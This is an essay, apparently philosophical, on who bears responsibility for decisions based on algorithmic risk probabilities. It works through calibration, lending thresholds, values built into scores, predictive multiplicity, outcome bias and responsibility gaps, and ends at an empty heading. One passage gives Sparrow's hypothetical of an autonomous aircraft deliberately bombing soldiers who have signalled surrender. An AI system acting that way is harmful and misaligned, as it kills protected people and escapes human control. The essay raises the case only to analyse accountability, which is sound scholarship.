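# Human responsibility for decisions informed by probabilistic algorithmic outputs

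## Probabilities, decisions and kinds of responsibility

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers often act on numbers supplied by algorithms. A lender may receive the probability that a borrower will default, a doctor the probability that a tumour is malignant, and a judge the probability that a defendant will reoffend. Someone then decides whether to grant the loan, whether to operate or what sentence to pass. Philosophers, lawyers and decision theorists disagree about who should make such decisions and who should be held responsible when they go wrong. Part of the disagreement is about algorithms, and the rest is about older questions of what a decision is and what makes a person responsible for one.

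For example, a bank's loan officer might receive an application for 10,000 euros. The bank buys scores from an outside agency, which reports a 10 per cent probability that the applicant will default, or fail to repay as agreed. The officer did not build the agency's model and has never seen its data, but has to approve or reject the loan. This arrangement is ordinary. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kreditverträge* reported in August 2026 that private agencies in Germany, such as Schufa, collect data to predict how likely a person is to pay bills on time, and that regional banks add their own factors.

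### What the number means

The applicant will either default or repay, so the figure of 10 per cent makes sense only when the applicant is considered as one of a group. Suppose the agency gives the same figure to 1,000 people and the bank lends to all of them. If about 100 default, the figure was right for the group. Statisticians call an algorithm calibrated if, of all the cases to which it gives probability p, a share p turn out positive. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) apply the same definition to medicine, where 10 in every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10 per cent should have or develop the disease.

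Poor calibration changes what people do. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which an earlier study had tested on two million British patients. The models were almost equally good at discrimination, meaning that they gave higher risks to patients who fell ill than to patients who did not. But only NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk above 20 per cent, they would treat 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using QRISK2-2011 and 206 using NICE Framingham. Using NICE Framingham would therefore nearly double the number of men treated, without anyone having decided to treat more.

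A model that is well calibrated in one place can be badly calibrated in another. A model developed where a disease is common will tend to overestimate risk where the disease is rarer, and calibration can also worsen as populations change over time. A bank could have the same problem if its customers differ from the borrowers on whom the agency fitted its model. Developers often don't check calibration. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, reports that calibration is the performance measure most commonly omitted from studies of machine-learning prediction models in medicine.

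Even a perfectly calibrated algorithm may not help the officer tell borrowers apart. An algorithm that ignores everything about the applicant and reports the overall default rate every time is calibrated, as Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, points out. If 100 of 1,000 borrowers default, an agency that reports 10 per cent for each of them is calibrated. A better agency might report 2 per cent for one half, of whom 10 default, and 18 per cent for the other half, of whom 90 do. Its reports are also calibrated, and they show the officer which borrowers are more likely to default.

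Calibration gives the officer a reason to take the figure at face value. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) states that people who act on a calibrated predictor can behave as though it were the best possible one, even when it is not. Simeone notes that this guarantee covers only ways of deciding that rely on the prediction alone. An officer who also has the applicant's account history may be able to do better.

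There is a further difficulty about single cases. The applicant might be self-employed, 29 years old, a tenant and a customer of long standing, and each of those groups has its own default rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) traces to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach: one case fits many classes, and each class suggests a different probability. Calibration does not remove the ambiguity. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) describes a pair of forecasters whose reports, recast as loans, look like this:

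| Applicants | Agency A reports | Agency B reports | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 300 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 200 |
| Next 300 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last 300 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 200 |

Both agencies are calibrated only if the defaults are those in the last column. Agency A reports one third for 600 people, of whom 200 default, and two thirds for 300, of whom 200 default. Agency B's totals are the same. Yet one agency gives an applicant in the first group a probability of one third, and the other gives the same applicant two thirds. In the middle group, both agencies report one third, but nobody defaults.

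It is debatable how serious this problem is. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not a real problem, because different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases and one can choose a method expected to be calibrated on the sets of interest. Someone still has to choose those sets, and in the loan case that is more likely to be the agency than the officer.

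### From a probability to a decision

Even if 10 per cent is the right figure, it does not settle whether to grant the loan. In decision theory, as Simeone sets it out, an agent needs a probability for each possible state of the world and a utility, which measures how good or bad each action would be in each state. The agency supplies only the probability, so the utility has to come from the lender, and it differs from one lender to the next. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) makes the same point about decisions that depend on the weather, where users of the same forecast face different costs. A bank with a wide interest margin may lend at 10 per cent, a small credit union with thin reserves may refuse, and a charity that finances people whom banks turn away may lend at 30. All three can accept the agency's figure and still decide differently, because each has its own threshold,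 the probability at which it switches from granting to refusing.

In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) imagines an algorithm that classifies a mole as potentially cancerous. Even if the doctor and patient believe the result, they may remove the mole, watch it for a while or forgo treatment, depending on what they value.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding commentary on the EU's AI Act, distinguish between predictions, recommendations and decisions. A prediction is an estimate of an unknown value from known ones, such as the figure of 10 per cent. A recommendation suggests an action, such as refusing the applicant, which a person may then evaluate. A decision is an outcome produced by a fully automated process, as when the bank's software sends the letter of refusal without human intervention. In the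 Commission's reading, a recommendation that software applies automatically becomes a decision. A bank could get the same result from a prediction alone if it programmed its software to refuse everyone above a certain figure.

The Commission thus speaks of machines making decisions. But *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) marks the word "decision" with an asterisk when it refers to a machine's output, to distinguish this from what people and institutions do.

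Zeiser similarly distinguishes descriptive systems, which state how things are or will probably be, from prescriptive systems, which recommend what to do. Risk scores are descriptive, including those from COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Some probabilities can be prescriptive, though. Zeiser cites a neural network for breast cancer that estimates how likely other physicians would be to choose each therapy, and whose designers invite doctors to read those probabilities as recommendation scores. Users can also fall into the habit of treating a description as an instruction, as when an officer sees 10 per cent and reads it as "refuse".

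### Five kinds of responsibility

Suppose the officer refuses, and the applicant loses the lease on a bakery. It later emerges that a telephone company had sent the agency an unpaid bill belonging to someone else with the same name. Without that bill, the agency would have reported 3 per cent. The question of who is responsible has at least five readings.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. Porter and colleagues, adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, count an actor as causally responsible if their contribution was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The telephone company, the agency and the officer all meet that test. Causal responsibility does not by itself imply blame, since a storm can also cause a loss.

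Accountability means being a fitting target of blame, praise or sanction. If the bank's head of credit knew for a year that the agency confused people with the same name and still renewed the contract, the head of credit is the obvious person to blame, while the officer may not have known about the problem.

Attributability concerns whose decision it was. A decision is attributable to a person when it expresses that person's value judgements. Suppose the bank's board adopted a rule to refuse anyone above 8 per cent because it cared more about security than growth, and the officer applied the rule but would have preferred to take the risk. The refusal expresses the board's values, not the officer's, even though the officer signed the letter.

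A person is answerable for a decision if they can explain and justify it and others can demand that they do so. In this case, perhaps nobody is fully answerable. The officer can cite the rule but cannot explain the score. An analyst at the agency can explain the score but does not know why the bank set its cutoff at 8 per cent.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or be punished. It can exist without moral fault. Under vicarious liability, for example, an employer pays for an employee's wrongs. If the baker has a legal claim for a wrong the officer committed, the bank may have to pay. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that one can bear vicarious responsibility without having contributed causally at all.

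One person is often responsible in all these senses, which is why everyday speech gets by with a single word. Researchers disagree somewhat about how far one sense can apply without the others. Zeiser gives the examples of a manager who takes the blame for an employee's decision, and of a user who relies on an opaque system and cannot explain the result but still deserves blame for negligence. Porter and colleagues treat attributability as necessary for accountability, so that nobody rightly takes the blame for something not attributable to them. Part of the disagreement is about what "attributable" means. For Porter and colleagues, an outcome is attributable to people who brought it about voluntarily and could have foreseen it. Zeiser also requires that the decision reflect their values. If an officer freely and knowingly applies the board's rule, the outcome is attributable to the officer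 under Porter and colleagues' definition but may not be under Zeiser's.

### When blame is fair

Philosophers usually set two conditions on blame. The control condition requires that the person could have acted otherwise and so affected the outcome. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or could reasonably have known, what the action might lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions because it separates freedom to choose from causal influence, while Porter and colleagues include that freedom in the control condition.

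Scores can reduce both a person's control over a decision and their knowledge of its basis. A loan officer whose software blocks every loan scored above 8 per cent has no control over the refusal. An officer who may override the block has some control, but how much is hard to say if they have four minutes for each file and a manager who counts overrides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2016 investigation of risk scores in American courts, which found that judges did not fully understand how the probabilities were produced, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. The loan officer is in much the same position. However, ignorance is not always an excuse. If colleagues had warned the officer about mistaken identities and a telephone call would have settled the matter, the officer could reasonably have known. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where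 a harm calls for someone to bear responsibility but no one fittingly can.

### Who decides and who answers

A bank's lending involves more than one decision, and different people can have authority over different decisions. A decision right is recognised authority over one of them. In the example, the board has the right to set the threshold, and the officer has the right to decide the case. A branch manager might have the right to override the officer, and a complaints department might have the right to reopen a refusal.

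The candidates for holding such a right, or for answering for its use, go beyond the bank's own staff:

- the user, here the loan officer;
- the manager who supervises the officer;
- the organisation, here the bank as an institution;
- the developers who built the agency's model;
- the suppliers of data, such as the telephone company;
- the system itself.

The last candidate above is the contentious one. Porter and colleagues exclude it, arguing that an AI system cannot choose to do other than it does. A long list of candidates also makes it harder to hold any one of them responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this "problem of many hands" with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and overconfidence all played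 a part, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person.

Who should make a decision and who should answer for it are separate questions. A bank could let software refuse loans on its own and have its head of credit promise in advance to take the blame for any mistake, which Zeiser, borrowing a phrase, calls "blank check responsibility". It could also leave every case to a loan officer but bear all the legal liability itself.

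Two families of views address both questions. Human-authorship accounts hold that only humans decide in the full sense, whatever part an algorithm plays in preparing the decision, and that only humans can bear responsibility for it.

Hybrid-agency accounts reject such a firm line. They often start from the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's observation that technological artefacts are "active mediators" of what people perceive and do. They hold that action and morality belong to people and technologies together, so the refusal of the loan comes from the officer and the score combined.

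## Who sets the threshold: how a probability becomes a decision

Decision theory gives a lender an exact rule for setting its threshold, based on how much it gains from a good loan and how much it loses on a bad one.

### The threshold formula

Suppose that a repaid loan is worth G to the bank, that a default costs it L, and that a refusal brings in nothing and costs nothing. If the applicant will default with probability p, the expected value of granting the loan is

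(1 − p) × G − p × L

The bank should lend when this is above zero, which is the case when

p < G / (G + L)

Suppose the bank earns 1,000 euros on the 10,000-euro loan if the borrower repays and loses 9,000 if the borrower defaults, since it usually recovers a little of the money. The threshold is then a default probability of 1,000/(1,000 + 9,000), or 10 per cent. The bank refuses an applicant with a 12 per cent probability of default because it would lose 200 euros on average (0.88 × 1,000 − 0.12 × 9,000 = −200).

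This calculation leaves out the applicant's interest in getting credit. If the bank adds 500 euros for that interest when the loan is repaid, G becomes 1,500 and the threshold rises to 14.3 per cent. The same applicant, with the same probability, now gets the loan. The bank could also count the harm that a default does to the borrower, who may face debt collectors and years of bad credit. If it values that harm at 2,000 euros, L becomes 11,000 and the threshold falls to exactly 12 per cent. Data from the agency cannot show which calculation is right, because they differ only in whose interests the bank includes and how heavily it weighs them.

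Only the ratio of L to G matters, so a lender can use the rule without putting a price on everything. One can also work backwards from a threshold to the values behind it. A threshold of 10 per cent means a default is nine times as bad as a repaid loan is good, and the board's cutoff of 8 per cent in the earlier example makes it 11.5 times as bad. If a repaid loan earns 1,000 euros, the board is acting as though a default cost 11,500, which is more than the bank lent. The board may have good reasons, such as thin reserves, or it may never have done the calculation.

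Sometimes a threshold is just a default setting. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) compares models on nine public credit-risk datasets, using the standard 50 per cent cutoff for all of them. This is harmless in a comparison of models, but a bank that kept this setting would lend to people with a 45 per cent chance of defaulting, as if a default cost no more than a repaid loan earned.

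The formula also assumes the bank should go by averages. A more cautious rule, called minimax, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A bank that followed it would never lend, because it can lose 9,000 euros by lending and nothing by refusing. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Jeffrey (1956) considered minimax far too pessimistic as a general rule. He accepted that people are right to be that cautious in some situations, but thought nobody had explained which.

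### Can an expert report only the probability?

Jeffrey was contributing to a dispute about whether scientists can keep out of such weighing altogether. Many philosophers of the time hoped so. As Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, they had separated the discovery of ideas from their justification, and reserved justification for reason and evidence alone. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values enter into justification too:

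1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, in the ethical sense.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compares a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Anyone would want to be much surer that the drug was safe than that the buckles were sound. He thinks this is a better argument than the usual ones, that scientists choose their topics and have prejudices like everyone else. Opponents could reply that choosing a topic comes before the science begins, and that good scientists try to overcome their prejudices. Neither reply works against Rudner, because he holds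 that even a perfectly unprejudiced scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough.

Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. A credit agency that labelled each applicant "creditworthy" or "not creditworthy" would take this risk on behalf of every bank that bought its labels.

Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. For example, tests on a sample may make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A vet may find that probability high enough to inoculate a pet monkey, while a doctor finds it too low to inoculate a child. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, one of them gets the wrong advice. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey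 would instead have the scientist give both of them the same probability and let each decide.

Rudner had already considered this solution in 1953. He argued that determining that the probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgements. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. It is hard to see how an agency could follow that advice. It could report the probability that its figure of 10 per cent is right, but it would then need a probability for that probability too, and at some point it has to send the bank a number. Jeffrey considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his own view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it, but he denied that they could save Rudner's view.

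Steele concedes in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument as it stood, but she defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Her case rests partly on the difference between private and public decisions, and a similar difference exists at a credit agency. An analyst can privately doubt the model for months, but the agency has to either sell the score or withhold it, and the better choice depends on what happens to borrowers if the score is wrong.

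### Values inside the score

An algorithm that outputs only probabilities is, to some extent, Jeffrey's ideal adviser, because lenders with different thresholds can buy the same score. A bank that revises its estimate of the cost of a default does not need a new model from the credit agency.

Many tools, however, don't pass on the probability in that form. Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes how the tool calculates a risk from 43 facts about a person and then assigns a level of low, medium or high. Prison staff use the level in evaluations that judges consider when an inmate asks for parole. Whoever chose the boundaries between the levels has already made the kind of judgement that Jeffrey wanted to leave to the user.

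Valuations can also enter a model during training. *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?* (Silk, 2021) summarises the philosopher Koray Karaca's argument that developers fitting a model to past cases choose whether to count all errors equally or some more heavily than others. Suppose the agency's developers count each past default nine times, because they consider defaults nine times as important. In a group where 10 per cent of borrowers default, the model will then report a 50 per cent probability of default. If the bank treats this as an ordinary probability and applies its own threshold of 10 per cent, it will have counted the cost of default twice.

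Even without such weights, developers make choices that involve values. The main argument of *On Predicting Recidivism* (Biddle, 2020) is that machine-learning systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions, because designing them requires people to make trade-offs. Developers of risk tools for courts and prisons, for example, make these trade-offs well before anyone sets a threshold.

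Developers first have to choose what to predict. "Reoffending" could mean being arrested again, being convicted again or going back to prison. Singh and Castillo report that COMPAS uses new arrests, while RisCanvi counts only people who receive a prison sentence and begin serving it within five years of release. Since police arrest members of some groups more often than others, a tool that predicts arrests will give those groups higher scores even if they commit no more crimes. Lenders face a similar choice, because a 10 per cent chance of paying a month late is quite different from a 10 per cent chance of never repaying.

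The choice of training data matters too. It takes five years to establish that someone has not reoffended by RisCanvi's definition, but a person who does reoffend may be back in prison within months. Singh and Castillo trained new models on everyone released from 2010 to 2014, and added people released from 2015 to 2018 who had already returned. As a result, about 55 per cent of the people in their training data had reoffended, compared with 29 per cent in their test data, which covered people released in 2019. They used this mixture because it gave more accurate results than the alternatives they tried. But such data will tend to make a model overestimate risk unless its developers correct for it, and the people it misjudges will then mostly be inmates who would have stayed out of prison.

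One standard of fairness, statistical parity, requires the tool to flag the same share of people in every group. Another, equalized odds, requires the same error rates in every group. In the Catalan data, 42 per cent of foreigners and 37 per cent of Spanish nationals reoffended. When reoffending rates differ between groups, no tool with any predictive power can meet both standards, so someone has to choose between them.

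Accuracy does not settle these questions. For people released in 2019, RisCanvi was right 71.5 per cent of the time, and the replacement that Singh and Castillo propose was right 71.2 per cent. But RisCanvi missed 84 per cent of those who reoffended and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of those who did not, while the replacement missed 31 per cent and wrongly flagged 28 per cent. Someone who cares mainly about preventing crime would replace RisCanvi, but someone who cares mainly about not holding people in prison needlessly might keep it.

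Jeffrey's division of labour therefore only partly works. The bank can decide for itself how much a default matters, but the agency has already decided what counts as a default, whose records to learn from and which errors to tolerate. An officer who doesn't know about those choices cannot allow for them, and Zeiser argues that such hidden values can make a decision less the officer's own.

### What the score leaves open about one person

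Even if the bank agreed with all of the agency's choices, the score might not be the only reasonable figure for an applicant. One reason is the reference class problem. In John Venn's example, retold in *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), the probability that John Smith, a man of 50, will die at 61 depends on which group of men he is compared with. The paper also reports the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that every major interpretation of probability faces some version of the problem. Even if there is a correct group for John Smith, an insurer may be unable to find out which it is.

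Doctors face the same difficulty with patients. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, traces criticism of giving a person a single risk back to 1866, and notes that valid medical methods can produce very different risks for the same patient. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that nobody can measure an individual probability, but one can measure the average for a large group and reject any model that gets it wrong. If the agency's model gives self-employed tenants an average default risk of 10 per cent, but 15 per cent of those tenants default, the model is wrong. Several models can pass many such tests and still disagree about the same tenant.

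*Does calibration mean what they say it means* argues that calibrating the scores separately for each group does not help. If the agency knew the right group for each applicant, it could look up that group's default rate instead.

Computer scientists call a closely related problem "predictive multiplicity". Developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for the same person. Studies have found quite different levels of disagreement between such models.

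Singh and Castillo compared 78 models that predicted reoffending about equally well. Two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91 per cent of the time, and for nearly 70 per cent of people all 78 agreed. Most of the remaining people were close to the threshold. The models agreed even though they gave quite different weights to the facts about each person. Earlier studies, including some on COMPAS data, found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that their models agreed more because the models had to meet extra requirements, for example that progress in rehabilitation must never raise a person's predicted risk.

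Disagreement was much more common in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with two models that predicted admission to a selective American university. The models used the same method but slightly different historical data. They were similarly accurate, yet they put over 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. This measure is stricter than Singh and Castillo's, because even a move from the fourth tenth to the fifth counts as a disagreement. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. Showing officers the more favourable score made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission. But the officers also read essays and recommendations, and the university never used the score as a cutoff. At a bank that refuses everyone above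 10 per cent, the choice of model would decide the outcome for any applicant whom the two models put on opposite sides of that line.

George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, study how much a predicted probability could have differed by chance. Some borrowers in a bank's records who repaid might easily have defaulted, and vice versa. Had they done so, the same method would have produced a different model. In a simple case where a group's estimate depends only on its own members, the variance of the estimate is roughly p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true default rate and n is the size of the group. If the true rate is 10 per cent, estimates typically vary by 0.3 percentage points for a group of 10,000 borrowers and by 3 points for a group of 100. An applicant who resembles few past borrowers could therefore get an estimate of 7 or 13 per cent by chance alone, and so fall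 on either side of a 10 per cent threshold.

George and colleagues also estimated this variation for 13 million American home loans in the records of the mortgage company Fannie Mae. For 98 per cent of the loans, the predicted chance of a late payment would typically have changed by less than one percentage point. The least stable prediction had a standard deviation of about 15 points. Borrowers who had fallen behind were more likely to have unstable predictions. This kind of chance therefore had little effect on most borrowers' scores, but it largely determined the scores of a few.

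A refusal is hard to justify for those few. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that American credit law requires lenders to justify refusing a loan, which is harder if an equally accurate model would have approved it. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), the researchers Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas called this a "crisis of justifiability" in 2022. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that if good models disagree sharply about a person, none of them can make a reliable prediction for that person.

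Better models can reduce the problem. In medical tasks, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that higher-capacity models disagreed less about patients because they were more accurate. Recalibrating models can help too, but Cavus found that when they were already well calibrated, it sometimes made both their calibration and their agreement worse. Cavus warns that someone with an interest in a particular case could choose the calibration method that gives the result they want, without making the model look worse in an audit.

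When the models still disagree, someone has to choose a figure, perhaps after sending the case to a person for review. Singh and Castillo propose a replacement for RisCanvi that gives each inmate the lowest risk that any of its 78 models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. It wrongly flagged 28 per cent of those who did not reoffend, compared with 43 per cent for a single model of the same type, but it missed 31 per cent of those who did reoffend, compared with 17 per cent for the single model.

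A bank could likewise use the lowest default probability that any good model gives, but the case for doing so is weaker because a loan that the borrower cannot repay harms the borrower as well as the bank. Whether to give applicants the benefit of the doubt depends on how bad a default is compared with a needless refusal, the same comparison that the threshold formula requires.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

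Now suppose the bank has chosen its threshold carefully and the scores are calibrated. It lends to 1,000 people who each have a 5 per cent predicted risk of default, and 50 of them default. The bank loses 450,000 euros on those 50 loans and earns 950,000 on the others. The 50 loans weren't mistakes, because nothing the officers could have known set those borrowers apart from the other 950. The bank could have avoided the losses only by refusing all 1,000 people and giving up a profit of 500,000 euros.

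People often judge such decisions by their results anyway, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to students, along with how each had turned out. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. They still rated the decision-maker's thinking as better when the outcome was good, although those who were asked said outcomes should not count.

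England's coach, Gareth Southgate, used algorithms to help choose his penalty takers for the final of the 2020 European football championship. Three of them failed to score, and England lost. House of Ethics' *Probability, causality, and how they impact responsibility*, an article on the defeat, calls his choice a "wrong decision" but acknowledges two sentences later that nobody could have judged it wrong before the kicks began.

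It can be rational to learn from outcomes. Suppose that 20 per cent of loan officers are careless, and that 10 per cent of the loans they approve default, compared with 5 per cent for careful officers. If a reviewer knows only that one of an officer's loans has defaulted, the probability that the officer is careless rises from 20 to 33 per cent. That is a reason to read the file, but it does little to justify blaming the officer. Once the reviewer has read the file and found that the officer made every proper check, the default adds little evidence of carelessness.

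A bank can learn much more from many outcomes than from one. If 90 of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted instead of the expected 50, bad luck in individual cases could hardly explain the difference. Either the scores understated the risk or something such as a recession had hit many borrowers at once. The bank would have reason to examine its scores and its threshold, even if no officer had done anything wrong.

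Outcome bias also affects approvals more than refusals, because the bank can see who approved a loan that defaulted, but nobody finds out when an officer refuses someone who would have repaid. An officer whose manager judges by results is therefore safer refusing, and may apply a stricter threshold than the board intended.

People should therefore answer mainly for the rule they set and the care they took. The board answers for how it weighed defaults against refusals, the agency for how it built the score, and the officer for checking what they reasonably could. On this view, a decision can be faulty even when it turns out well. An officer who refused the baker without checking, despite warnings about mistaken identities, would be at fault even if the baker would have defaulted.

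The difficulty for this view is moral luck. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams, who made the term familiar in the 1970s, pointed out that people commonly blame one another for things that depended partly on chance. In Nagel's example, a drunk driver's car swerves onto the pavement. Most people will blame the driver much more if he kills a pedestrian than if nobody is there and he has only been reckless.

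Two hypothetical loan officers each skip the required check of an applicant's payslips. One borrower repays, but the other has invented a job and defaults. If people should answer only for the care they took, the two officers deserve equal blame. The control condition supports this, because neither officer could control whether the applicant was honest. Yet many people would blame the second officer more, just as they would the driver who killed someone.

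One reply is that the officers are equally blameworthy but owe different things. The second officer must explain a loss and perhaps compensate for it, so the outcome affects answerability and liability but not accountability. This fits the loan case well but is less convincing for the driver, since many people feel that killing someone makes him more blameworthy as well as more liable.

But even if outcomes can increase blame, it does not follow that they can create it. Suppose both officers had checked the payslips and followed a reasonable rule, and one of the borrowers had still defaulted. Neither officer would have been careless, so there would be no blame for the default to increase. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not, and people would think it strange if he didn't, but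 they would also try to persuade him that he was not to blame. A careful officer whose borrower defaults is in a similar position on a much smaller scale. The officer may regret the loan and should be ready to explain it, but does not deserve blame.

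## The responsibility gap argument and the replies to it

Some philosophers argue that learning machines cause harms for which nobody is to blame, though somebody ought to be. Matthias named this problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. By contrast, few people mind that nobody is to blame when a borrower defaults on a loan that a careful officer approved.

### Two versions of the argument

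Matthias starts from ordinary machines. The manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, which gives the operator control over it. If the machine behaves as the manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. He thinks that machine learning breaks this arrangement:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
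2. A learning machine changes its own behaviour in use, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict or control what it does.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system in an office tower that keeps adjusting to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average in the long run, but could not have foreseen this wait. Since the system learns by trial and error, occasional failures are part of how it works. Matthias does not think society can do without such machines, so he wants a moral and legal way to deal with the responsibility gap.

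Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, draws a harsher conclusion about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be costly. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A way of fighting is acceptable only if someone is normally responsible for the deaths it causes.
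2. The weapon's designers are not responsible for choices they could neither control nor predict.
3. The officer who sends it out is not responsible, because the officer's orders do not determine which targets it picks.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish a machine.
5. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

The opening premise rests on respect for the enemy. Sparrow thinks killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. He accepts that wars contain accidents for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically produce such deaths. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes a passage in which he also admits that armies could simply insist on blaming the officer. They would then sometimes blame officers for things the officers did not control.

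The philosopher Trystan Goetze applies the argument to lending in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. If a bank's software decides on loans by itself, nobody at the bank controls the individual decision, and if nobody can explain the model, nobody can predict the decision either.

### Controlling a risk without controlling the outcome

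In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) rejects the premise about control. He argues that an officer might not control whether an autonomous weapon bombs a particular group of soldiers, but does control whether anyone in the area faces that risk. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if the commander gave the order and would not occur otherwise.

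Suppose a bank's board orders its staff to lend to every applicant with a default probability below 10 per cent. Some of those borrowers will default. Without the order, the bank would make no loans and have no defaults. The board therefore controls whether the bank has defaults, but not whether any particular borrower defaults. Himmelreich claims only that such control partly grounds responsibility. This limit is sensible because a board can be responsible for taking a risk without being to blame for every loss that follows.

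Matthias considered something like this reply and dismissed it. Knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a given lift will, so he thought the statistic useless for settling responsibility. But a surgeon cannot guarantee success either, and patients still expect the surgeon to know the death rate and to operate only when the risk is worth taking. The building's owner can learn from an error rate what risk the lifts impose, though not why the executive had to wait. Himmelreich's reply depends on the owner knowing that risk.

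Other critics deny the gap on related grounds. In 2022 the philosopher Peter Königs asked when gaps would occur if people who knowingly use a risky system are responsible for taking the risk, and why any gaps would be bad. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, describe two common strategies. One appeals to accepted standards. A buyer may accept batches with up to 2.5 per cent defective goods, and a hospital might similarly accept a tool that gets 97.5 per cent of diagnoses right, counting the rest as tolerable errors rather than wrongs. The other traces responsibility to whoever chose to use the machine. Ezio Di Nucci argues that clinicians who let software draw lots for scarce treatment are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board.

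Lang and colleagues find neither strategy sufficient. They argue that a tool can meet the medical profession's standard even if that standard is not morally good enough. They also argue that the clinicians in Di Nucci's example had already decided to leave the matter to chance, whereas a doctor who weighs a machine's diagnosis against her own has not. The objection about standards is fair, but it does not re-establish a responsibility gap, because if 2.5 per cent is too many errors, the people who accepted that rate can be blamed.

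*Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2024) traces part of this dispute to a question older than AI, whether people are responsible because they have certain capacities, such as control, or because others fittingly hold them responsible. On the first view, a loss of control can leave nobody responsible. The second view allows the practice of holding people responsible to adapt to new technology. Daniel Tigard takes roughly this position and denies that technology creates a gap at all. Oimann and Tollon found no author who holds the second view and still believes in the gap.

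Putting the practice of blame first may make responsibility too easy to establish. Small children would not become blameworthy just because most people began to blame them. Defenders of the view reply that blame must also be fitting. But to explain why it does not fit small children, they are likely to mention what children can understand and control, and Matthias began from those same conditions.

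### Blaming the machine

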